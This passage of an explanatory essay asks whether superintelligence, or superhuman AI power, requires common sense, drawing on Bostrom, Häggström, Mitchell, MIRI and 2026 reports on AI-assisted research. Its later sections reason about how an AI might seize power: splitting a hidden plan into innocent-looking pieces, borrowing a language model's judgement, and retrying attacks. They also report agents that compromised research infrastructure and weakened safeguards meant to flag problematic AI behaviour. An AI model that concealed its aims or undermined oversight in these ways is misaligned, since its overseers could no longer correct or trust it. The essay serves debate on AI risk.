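A robot's hardware also limits what it can do. One way to measure this limit is to have an expert control the same robot. If the expert also fails, a better model may not help much. In the UR5e comparison, skilled operators did no better than π0.7 on an arm whose weight and imprecise grippers hindered them. More complicated hardware does not always help. Gemini Robotics 2 did better with two-fingered grippers than with five-fingered hands on most tasks, although the tasks were different. A hand with 22 independent movements can in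 principle do more than a gripper, but it also gives the model many more ways to make a mistake.

A shortage of data is behind many of the failures of dexterity. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had recorded the exact movements of their joints while sweeping a floor. Companies have to make such recordings, and an hour of recording usually takes an hour to make. According to its full title, the 2026 paper *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. That is about 50 years of full-time work for one person, but only a tenth of the amount of video that V-JEPA 2 learned from.

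Developers are trying to get more out of the data they have. Parada reports that DeepMind's smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, usually fewer than 200 examples. Simulations and generated worlds can supply practice, and π0.7 can learn from failed attempts. But in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the DeepMind robotics director Kanishka Rao says robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. A robot that learned as fast as a person would not need 100,000 hours of recordings, so the data shortage is partly due to a weakness in how the models learn.

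Coaching may be the easiest remedy for failures like the one with the air fryer, because anyone who can describe a task can provide it. A planning model such as ER 2 could replace the human coach, but it would have to track the robot's progress and notice when a step has gone wrong. In a test that divides each task into five stages, ER 2 identified the current stage correctly 57.4% of the time, the best score of the five models in Google's comparison.

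## Does the word superintelligence already include common sense?

On the strictest definition, superintelligence includes common sense. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Working out that a sofa won't fit through a cat flap is an intellectual activity, so a machine that can't do it is not ultraintelligent. Good also expected everyday understanding for a practical reason, because the machine would have to handle ordinary language easily for its instructor to teach it quickly, much as one teaches a child.

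Later definitions allow exceptions. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) requires an intellect to be much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The definition in his 2014 book covers "virtually all domains of interest" but names none. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which calls for a ban on developing it, describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses the weaker phrase "most cognitive tasks".

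| Definition | What the system must be better at | Does this require common sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Yes |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills | Yes, because both of the named skills depend on it |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Depends on how one counts domains |
| Future of Life Institute, statement, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Probably, because so many tasks involve it |
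| Future of Life Institute, press release, 2025 | Most cognitive tasks | No |

Bostrom's 2014 wording, "virtually all", probably allows isolated gaps, such as being bad at guessing the weight of a suitcase, but not a general lack of common sense. Suppose that human thinking divides into 100 domains and that a superintelligence may fall short in five. (Both numbers are invented.) If common sense is a single domain, like organic chemistry or contract law, a superintelligence could lack it. But if space, time, physical objects, actions and other people's aims each count as a domain, lacking common sense would use up all five exceptions. It would also cause failures in other domains, since lawyers and shopkeepers rely on common sense all day.

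In 1998, Bostrom denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because it can't do something as ordinary as hold a real-time conversation. But the economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). A superintelligence of this kind has common sense because it includes people.

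The requirement to "greatly exceed" people is also odd when applied to common sense. Nothing could be much better than an adult at predicting that a cup pushed off a table will fall. A machine could be faster, or make fewer mistakes in unusual situations, but for most everyday judgements it can at best match a careful adult.

### One scale for all minds

People often skip this check of domains because they picture intelligence as a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel describe this picture and argue against it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They attribute it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to become gradually less narrow until it was as flexible as a person. They also attribute it to Bostrom, who described a system that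 reaches the human baseline, then equals all of humanity combined, and finally far exceeds it. Any graph of an "intelligence explosion" also relies on this picture, because its vertical axis has to show intelligence as a single quantity.

On such a scale, a system above the human level already has every ability ranked below it, including common sense. By the same reasoning, a model that recommends walking to the car wash must still be below the human level, whatever else it can do.

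Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that "human level" is a poor unit of measurement. It shifts over time. For example, people regarded mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect until computers achieved it. It also favours whatever our own species does well. People easily learn to speak but can keep very little in working memory, and a dolphin might measure intelligence by echolocation, which we do poorly.

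Their more serious objection is that any overall score is arbitrary. Whoever calculates one has to divide thinking into types of task and decide how much each type counts. The following invented scores show how much these choices matter.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Everyday judgement | Average with equal weights | Average with everyday judgement counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | 20 | 50 | 90 | 53 | 72 |
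| An AI system | 95 | 80 | 40 | 72 | 56 |

Whether the AI system or the adult has the higher average depends on how the abilities are weighted, and no fact about either of them determines which weights are right. An IQ test doesn't solve this problem. People who are good at its puzzles may also tend to be good at other things, but the same need not be true of AI systems.

Bostrom wrote that if we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would not know whether it had the general intelligence of a normal adult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes this remark in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). Bostrom also acknowledged that treating intelligence as a single dimension is a simplification. But in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) thought that important parts of Bostrom's argument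 depended on that simplification, especially the expectation that AI would move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They consider it more general if it works for more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, sometimes in the same domain.

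Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label the objects in pictures. A classifier may identify objects correctly under a huge range of conditions and then fail after a change to the picture that no person can see. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This finding counts against critics who took such failures as proof that the programs had learned nothing about the objects. The classifiers were using a different method from ours, and it fails in different cases. People have blind spots too, and nobody thinks that falling for an optical illusion proves a lack of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre error nor one excellent test result shows whether a system has outstanding general intelligence.

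This is right about single errors, but the comparison with illusions is too generous to a system that errs often. Illusions seldom lead anyone to do something harmful, whereas an agent that invoices strangers for work it never did has caused real trouble. Abilities can also rise together without forming an exact scale. Good sprinters tend to be good jumpers, so it makes sense to call someone fit. Language models' scores on SimpleBench rose along with their other abilities, but the link is loose. Relative to human performance, Gemini 3 Pro did much better on SimpleBench than at finding its way around a building from a video.

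Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because a system that beats people in every domain has the higher average however the domains are weighted. The argument against a single scale does undermine the assumption that a system far ahead of us in most ways must also be ahead in common sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to become extremely capable but with gaps than to outperform people at virtually everything.

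They take this idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI with such gaps a "savant system". Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses "hyperintelligent AI" to cover both savant systems and superintelligence. Her examples of savants are chatbots, which can combine information from many subjects, unlike a chess program. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invent facts and agree too readily with their users. (The name comes from savant syndrome, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find that concept deeply problematic.)

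Schneider also argues that AI need not match people before it surpasses them. She defines "strict AGI" as a system that performs like a normal human across cognitive tasks. A chatbot could meet that standard only if its developers removed its superhuman abilities, which they have no reason to do. A savant system might therefore fill its gaps one by one and become a superintelligence without ever having resembled a person. Common sense could be the last gap to close. Schneider also allows that some gaps may never close, perhaps including reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

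### Is common sense whatever machines can't do yet?

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* that "common sense" tends to be a label for any ability in which people still outperform AI. Critics of AI often treat a silly mistake as evidence that AGI is a long way off. In 2020, for example, an AI-controlled television camera at a football match kept following a linesman's bald head instead of the ball. Häggström defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, so until it exists, people will be better at something, and critics can call that something common sense. This will be true even on the day before AGI arrives, so such failures can't show that it is far away.

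Probability theory gives the same result. Evidence changes the odds according to this rule:

```
new odds that AGI is far off  =  old odds ×  P(evidence if AGI is far off)

-----------------------------

P(evidence if AGI is near)
```

If the only evidence is that someone has found a task that people do better, both probabilities are close to 1, and the odds barely change.

However, the label "common sense" does not fit everything that people might still do better than machines. If composing fugues were the last such skill, nobody would call it common sense. Researchers can also fix the meaning in advance, for instance by taking Davis's standard of what a typical seven-year-old knows and writing a set of questions to test it. Machines could pass that test long before AGI exists, or fail it badly, so the result would be informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best systems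 get half the questions wrong, and that this result has a probability of 0.6 if AGI is decades away but only 0.1 if it is two years away. The result would then multiply the odds that AGI is decades away, rather than two years away, by six. Häggström's argument therefore works against anecdotes like the bald linesman, but not against a large gap on a fixed test.

A fixed test may still measure the wrong thing. When language models passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of its designers decided that it had not required common sense. Such a change of mind can be legitimate, even though it looks like the relabelling Häggström complains about. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, but machines can often score well through statistical shortcuts. Critics would be more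 convincing if they said before the test what a pass would prove, and looked for shortcuts before they knew the results.

Even a good test measures ability at only one moment, but forecasting requires a trend. By November 2026, the best models played the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 well, although near-zero scores in March could easily have suggested that this was decades away. A gap that stayed the same size through several generations of models would be much better evidence that AGI is far off.

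### Can general intelligence exist without common sense?

Mitchell thinks general intelligence requires common sense in fact, not only by definition. Her 2019 opinion article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent climate control system, given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell doubts that such a machine is possible. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects the goals of a generally intelligent machine to develop in the same way, alongside the common sense, values and social judgement "without which general intelligence cannot exist". She admits that she can't prove this.

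There is some support for Mitchell's view. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she notes that human learning depends on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on cooperation and imitation. The expert systems of the 1980s often failed in new situations, which she attributes to their lacking the common sense that human experts used without writing it down. Davis adds that a master manipulator would need to understand what people consider moral, since an AI that came across as completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage. Language models also fit Mitchell's view, because they gained much of their common sense along with their other abilities.

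Mitchell's doubt that a machine could combine general intelligence with a computer's speed and precision has held up less well. She cites Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, because its thoughts would have no access to the circuits that do the adding. A language model can't use those circuits directly, but it can write a program that does. GPT-6 Astra did much the same when it wrote code to find its way through a maze.

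Even if Mitchell is right that general intelligence requires common sense, Russell's machine could still be dangerous, because understanding what people value is different from valuing it. MIRI makes this point in reply to Davis, who saw no technical difficulty in getting an AI that understood human morality to follow it. A person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Similarly, the climate system might have enough common sense to know that nobody wanted it to kill people, and still kill them because its objective covers only carbon dioxide.

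A 2026 forum essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, explains why intelligence and common sense may have come together so far. Evolution gave people social instincts, and language models learned largely by imitating people. The essay argues that a system that instead searches for whatever actions best achieve an objective would lack the restraint these instincts provide, unless its developers found a way to add it. Its forecast that superintelligence will work this way is speculative.

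Mitchell can answer that a machine embedded in human society would pick up human values as well as knowledge. But her evidence comes mainly from one species, humans, whose abilities and motives evolved together. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, with little human writing, would be a better test of her view. If it became good at a wide range of tasks but remained very poor at everyday social judgement, she would be wrong about what general intelligence requires. Her view would look much stronger if such systems kept getting stuck until they learned from people.

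## Could an AI gain superhuman power without common sense?

An AI system that lacks common sense might fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still be more powerful than people. Power here means the ability to make large changes in the world, including ones that people try to prevent. Whether such a system could exist depends on the other two senses of "necessary". Developers may be unable to build it without also giving it common sense, or it may be unable to do much with its other abilities until it has common sense.

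### The case for necessity

The argument that power requires common sense has three premises:

1. To bring about large changes on purpose, a system has to choose actions that lead to them.
2. To choose such actions, it has to predict what they would do to objects and how people would respond.
3. Predicting these things is real-world reasoning.

If all three are true, a system without real-world reasoning can't cause large changes on purpose, though it might cause them by accident. A computer virus can shut down a hospital without predicting anything, but it can't adapt when the staff switch to paper records.

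The second premise is doubtful, because a system can find an action that works without making its own predictions. It can try many actions and keep the successful ones, or ask someone else what would happen.

The third premise doesn't fit every technical discovery. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Their statements followed recent advances in cryptography, some of which came from AI. A purely mathematical result can therefore force banks and governments to replace their software, and finding one doesn't require knowing how people behave. But exploiting a broken code requires knowing which messages are worth reading and what to do with them, so the premise fits using a discovery better than making one.

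The philosophers Jebari and Lundborg make a related distinction in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020) between being very intelligent and being a general agent, one that can act in many contexts. People who worry about AI often assume that it will be both. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, can only choose moves in board games.

### Which abilities would a takeover require?

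Häggström, who criticised the use of "common sense" as a label for whatever machines can't do yet, also doubts that AI needs common sense to become dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (Häggström, 2022) challenges the "implicit and unwarranted" assumption that AI must reach AGI before it can start to improve itself and take control. Many people make this assumption, and imagine developers adding everyday abilities one after another until they reach AGI. In Häggström's view, we should ask which abilities an AI would need to seize power from people, which might be far fewer than all the abilities people have.

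Häggström thinks skill at board games matters little for gaining superhuman power, and skill at building advanced AI is probably key. He also considers language important, because people control the world largely by speaking and writing. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, he thought it possible that simply making such models larger would supply the crucial ingredient.

Häggström's question is a good one, but language is an awkward example for his argument. To persuade an official or instruct a building crew, a system has to know what they take for granted. Language models also picked up a good deal of common sense while learning to write. An AI that took power by talking to people would therefore probably have common sense, at least about people. His argument works better for abilities that involve people less, such as AI research or breaking into computers.

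### The Sokoban example

Häggström uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a maze and pushes boxes onto marked squares, to show that a system can excel at a task without common sense about it. The player can't pull boxes, and pushing one out of a corner would require standing inside a wall, so a box in a corner is stuck forever. Every human player soon notices this. According to Häggström, an AI system became superhuman at Sokoban "apparently without acquiring" that insight.

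Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021) describe the system in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*. They used a collection of 3,362 puzzles, including 225 that none of the four leading specialised programs had solved. Their system solved 179 of these. One solution was 210 steps long, and they estimate that the best specialised program would have needed 682 days to find it.

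The system combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible push and estimates how many steps remain. The search then simulates 1,600 continuations, favouring pushes that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The system makes the push that the search explored most, and repeats this process until it solves the puzzle or reaches 2,000 moves.

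An untrained network can't solve a hard puzzle even once, so it has nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore made 10,000 easier versions of each puzzle by removing some of the boxes. To pick versions at the right level, the system scores each one after every attempt:

```
usefulness  = (result − history)²
new history = α × history + (1 − α) × result
```

The result is 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for an unsolved one, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the history changes. A puzzle that the system has always failed has a history of 0, so another failure gives it a usefulness of 0. The first success gives it a usefulness of 1. If α is 0.9, the history then rises to 0.1, and a second success gives it a usefulness of 0.81. With more successes, the usefulness falls towards 0 and the system moves on to harder versions. With this rule and several other improvements,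 the system solved 146 of the hard puzzles. Practice on the 3,137 easier puzzles in the collection raised the total to 179.

Feng and colleagues don't say that their system lacks the insight about corners, and they never tested for it. They conclude that the network "successfully captures a significant amount of domain knowledge". Häggström also cites a podcast interview with Selman, which may be the source of the claim.

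Some details of the training make the claim plausible. The network learned only from successful attempts, so no position in its training data was labeled hopeless. It could have learned to avoid corners just because boxes seldom end up there in solutions, without learning the general rule that a box in a corner is stuck. But one such mistake ruins a solution of several hundred pushes, so the whole system must avoid nearly all of them. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the network an easy board with one box in a corner and checking how many steps it predicts the solution will take. A prediction of about 20 would mean it hasn't learned that the box is stuck.

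Even then, the system could use search as a substitute. When the network suggests a bad push, the search can test the moves that could follow and find that none of them work. A person who understands corners rejects the push at once, but the system may have to simulate many continuations to reach the same decision.

### Exact rules and free retries

This substitute depends on two features of Sokoban. The program has the exact rules, so a simulated push always has the same effect as a real one. It can also retry without penalty, because the computer can restore an earlier position even though many pushes can't be undone within the game. A solution of 210 pushes, with 1,600 simulations for each, takes 336,000 simulated continuations.

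A system trying to take power would rarely have either advantage. Nobody has an exact simulator of a parliament or a police force. If a plan to deceive a bank fails, the bank may call the police and warn other banks, so the second attempt will be harder than the first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar response to a July 2026 incident in which agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with many more restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

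The same incident is also evidence for Häggström's view, however, because the agents got in. Computers follow exact rules, and an agent can often try thousands of attacks before anyone notices. Some attempts to deceive people are also easy to repeat. If a crude fraudulent message fools one recipient in a thousand, a system that understands people badly can still deceive about 100 people by sending it to 100,000. Retrying is harder when the system needs one particular person to believe it, or when its victims share their experiences.

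Häggström writes that nobody has given a clear argument that a system without common sense couldn't solve a larger problem, such as taking over the world. The differences between Sokoban and the world provide part of such an argument, though not a proof. The Sokoban system succeeded under conditions that a takeover would mostly lack.

### Bostrom's route through self-improvement

According to Bostrom, an AI system might get around this difficulty just by being good at improving AI, because it could then acquire the other abilities it lacks. MIRI's reply to Davis uses computer vision as an example. Developers wouldn't have to solve vision first if they could build a very capable system that can't see and give it the problem. By the same reasoning, a system without common sense might build a successor that has it.

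MIRI prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. People may be able to create systems that program better than people do. These systems could create still better programmers, and so on. If programming ability correlates with various kinds of reasoning ability, those will increase rapidly too, unless something prevents it.

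How rapidly depends on whether the problems become harder faster than the systems become better at solving them. In a simple model:

```
time for next generation = time for last generation ×
    (increase in difficulty / increase in research ability)
```

Suppose that the first generation takes 12 months and each generation is 1.5 times as good at research as the one before.

| How much harder the problems get each time | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
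|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 times as hard | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twice as hard | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 28.4 months |

In the first row, the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations there are. Real growth couldn't continue this way indefinitely, and Bostrom notes that it would slow at the latest when systems approached the physical limits of computing. In the last row, the systems keep improving but ever more slowly. The argument for an intelligence explosion therefore needs evidence about how difficult further improvements are, as well as evidence that AI can do research.

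The answer also depends on whether common sense would improve along with research ability. MIRI asks whether other abilities might lag far behind the ones that "explode", and expects AI to specialise. A self-improving system would probably learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering is useful for almost any goal. Common sense is too, so a system with plans for the outside world would have good reason to acquire it.

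The history of language models suggests that an AI could gain superhuman power without common sense. Researchers never managed to write down what everybody knows, but they found a training method through which models learned much of it. An AI could improve that method without understanding everyday things such as kitchens, but it would need a way to recognise success. MIRI points out that people can judge a program's progress at vision more easily than its progress on ethical questions, where they disagree. Common sense is probably somewhere in between. People mostly agree on the answers, but a system that lacked common sense could not write good test questions. It would have to rely on questions from people, and it might find a way to raise its score without gaining common sense.

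### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

By late 2026 AI had become very good at mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The first version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

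This supports Häggström's view that an AI can have some abilities without others. AI has answered a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for more than 160 years, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost money on all five small businesses it started. But these results don't show that a system with no common sense can do such mathematics. Claude learned a great deal about everyday life from an enormous amount of human writing, even if it doesn't always use that knowledge.

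Mathematics is also more like Sokoban than politics. The rules are exact, failed attempts can be retried without penalty, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step. Without such checks, errors are easier to miss. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results, many but not all of them with formal proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

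Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar pattern in AI progress as a whole. Three measures show an acceleration, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR likewise expects the length of task that AI can handle to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

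For Bostrom's route, the important question is how well AI does AI research. In September, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

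| Task | Success rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October 2026 |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October 2026 |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October 2026 |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | August to mid-October 2026 |

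OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase since March may not reflect ability alone. The difference between 79% and 25% also isn't obviously related to common sense, because code for serving models is a specialised subject that hardly any adult knows about.

A 46% success rate is still far too low for research without people. If a project consisted of four such tasks in a row and each attempt were independent, an agent would complete the project only about 4% of the time. But if it could recognise a failure and try each task up to three times, it would finish about half the time. The ability to check results can therefore matter more than the success rate on a single attempt, which is another reason AI may advance much faster in some areas than in others.

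### Does AI research need everyday judgement?

People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up or release a model. The company's September report classified its agents' work, and only a tiny part of that work was high-level planning. From roughly February to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

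Some of this help is presumably common sense, such as telling an agent what a colleague meant but didn't write. But much of it is research judgement, such as choosing the more promising of two experiments. That takes experience most adults don't have, so an agent that chooses badly doesn't necessarily lack common sense.

In November, OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company criticised their agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the company sampled for its report. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would continue to have better ideas.

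Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI could automate research while remaining weak at most other work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that researchers do much more than abstract reasoning. Many also handle equipment and coordinate with other people, so an AI that could fully replace researchers could probably do most other jobs. If this is right, AI would need common sense and everyday competence before it could improve itself without people.

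Their argument is strongest for laboratory sciences. AI research takes place mostly on computers, where an agent can start a training run without physical work. But the research still requires understanding other people, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck as agents take over the rest. If judgement turns out to be one of these tasks, faster programming will help less and less.

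### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The clearest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI, METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) But METR had no control group, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, and clearly defined tasks are the kind AI does best.

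In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor Grendel1209 (2026) questions whether AI doubled the pace at Anthropic, because they would then expect a large effect at OpenAI too. OpenAI's figures show that its researchers used far more AI in the autumn than in July, but the number of experiments per researcher hardly rose. The objection is reasonable, but researchers may have run better experiments instead of more of them, and a shortage of computing power could have limited the number.

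The number of hours that agents work is also a poor guide to the value of what they do. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's hour were as valuable as a researcher's, the company would have been doing nearly seven times as much research as its staff could do alone, but nobody has reported a speed-up of that size.

Google DeepMind's position is harder to interpret. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

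The two accounts may describe different things. The October report measured the pace of progress, whereas Kavukcuoglu described what had contributed to it, and AI can contribute a lot without progress getting faster. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself. An interview about a successful product is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

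Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise states that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor, and that this outcome isn't inevitable. The beginning of Bostrom's route has become realistic, since AI now does a substantial part of AI research. But all the evidence comes from AI working with people who can supply the judgement and common sense it lacks, so the evidence doesn't show whether the process would continue without them.

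### Intelligence and power

Even an AI that succeeds in improving itself might gain less power than Bostrom expects. In his review of Bostrom's book, Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence always brings a large gain in power. Bostrom observed that a fairly small increase in brain size made people enormously more powerful than other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as we compare to a mouse, but the difference might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. Davis also thinks greater speed only saves time, because a machine ten times slower can do the same things if it has ten times as long.

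MIRI answers that time is what matters. A group of AI scientists that thought a million times as fast as people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. MIRI compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. Such a person could conceivably become dominant.

The comparison illustrates the advantage of knowledge, but the time traveller also has a lifetime's experience of people. They know that a king is likely to be proud, that guards get bored, and that neighbours talk. Someone who understood modern engineering but none of this might not survive long enough to build anything. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about a system without common sense.

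MIRI acknowledges that the need for experiments also limits speed. If a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, building it may take longer than thinking about the results. Many facts about people also take time to learn. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person can't find out how voters will react to a scandal a million times sooner, unless it can predict their reaction from what it already knows. Common sense makes many such predictions possible without an experiment. A very fast system would therefore lose more by lacking it than a slow one would, because it would spend nearly all of its time waiting for results.

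Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this kind of objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance, because some knowledge comes only from using a system in real conditions, where mistakes have serious consequences. They add that organisations and laws change slowly, and that people can limit how much power they give to AI even if its abilities keep growing.

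These limits constrain a company that needs permission and customers more than a system that ignores the law. A program doesn't need a safety certificate to break into a network. But it still has to learn how the people who run the network behave, and it may not get a second chance if it guesses wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives us reason to expect slower change, and perhaps more warning, but it doesn't prove that AI can't become very powerful.

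### Borrowing common sense

A powerful system might not need common sense of its own if it could draw on another source. MYCIN relied on doctors for common sense, and the agent that ran the café in Stockholm relied on the café's staff.

The most obvious source of common sense is people. A system could describe its plan to someone and ask what would go wrong. This works well for plans that people approve of, but a system trying to take power would have to hide its aim. It might divide the plan into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different person, but knowing what looks harmless to people itself requires common sense. Each person would also correct only their own piece, so nobody would notice if the pieces didn't fit together.

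A brilliant AI without common sense could instead have a language model check every plan. By late 2026 many language models had a fair amount of common sense, and anyone could download some of them. This may be the most serious problem for the claim that power requires common sense. Defenders of the claim can answer that the two systems together have common sense, so the premises still hold for the combination. That is true, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because common sense would be necessary but easy to obtain.

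Borrowing common sense may still work badly. A system that doesn't notice anything odd about a plan has no reason to ask for advice. It could ask about every step to be safe, but a checker that overlooks unstated requirements, as many models did with the car wash, will miss some problems. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, 1% of them contain a mistake, and the checker catches 95% of the mistakes. Five mistakes would remain, which a business can usually survive, but even one might ruin a secret plan.

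Experiments are the remaining source. They are cheap and fast inside a computer, where a system can restore a backup after each failure. In the real world, they cost money and attract attention, and some can't be repeated. A system could reduce the risk by starting with small, legal experiments, such as running an honest online shop for a few years to learn how customers behave. But it would then acquire much of the common sense it was trying to do without.

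A system could probably gain a lot of power by borrowing people's common sense, especially in software and when people cooperate. It would struggle much more with a long plan that many people opposed, because it could run few experiments safely and would have few people to ask.

### Harm from misunderstanding and from indifference

A system doesn't need superhuman power to do harm, and poor understanding can make it more dangerous. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), the computer scientist Alan Bundy argued that worrying about machines that are too smart distracts people from the danger of machines that are too dumb. If people put a program in charge of something important because it does well on tests, it may fail in a situation that any adult would understand. In 2012, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy described a "Singularity Paradox", in which people fear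 that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. For example, a machine told to make everyone happy might drug the whole population.

The paradox has two possible solutions. The machine may misunderstand the instruction, or, like the climate control system in Russell's example, it may know that nobody wanted the drugs but give them anyway. Better common sense would help only in the first case.

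EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October 2026 about two coding agents that weakened the company's internal safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. An agent might do this because it mistakes a safeguard for faulty code, or because the safeguard is in its way and it doesn't care what the safeguard is for. It can be difficult to tell which has happened because the result is the same, but an agent that misunderstood needs a better explanation, while one that didn't care needs different motives.

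To make use of an AI's understanding, Davis proposed that its developers choose a group of admirable dead people and tell it to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. The AI would know their views from their biographies, and it couldn't manipulate them because they are dead. Davis acknowledged that this would work only with an AI that already understood a great deal.

MIRI objected that developers would face a problem whether they tried this before or after they had such an AI. Before, they would have to define ideas like "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. Afterwards, they would already have to trust the AI to interpret the instruction honestly. Language models have largely removed the first difficulty, since they can discuss what Gandhi would have disapproved of although nobody has defined him in code. The second remains, because a model that can describe what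 Gandhi would disapprove of can use the same knowledge to hide such things from people who share his standards.

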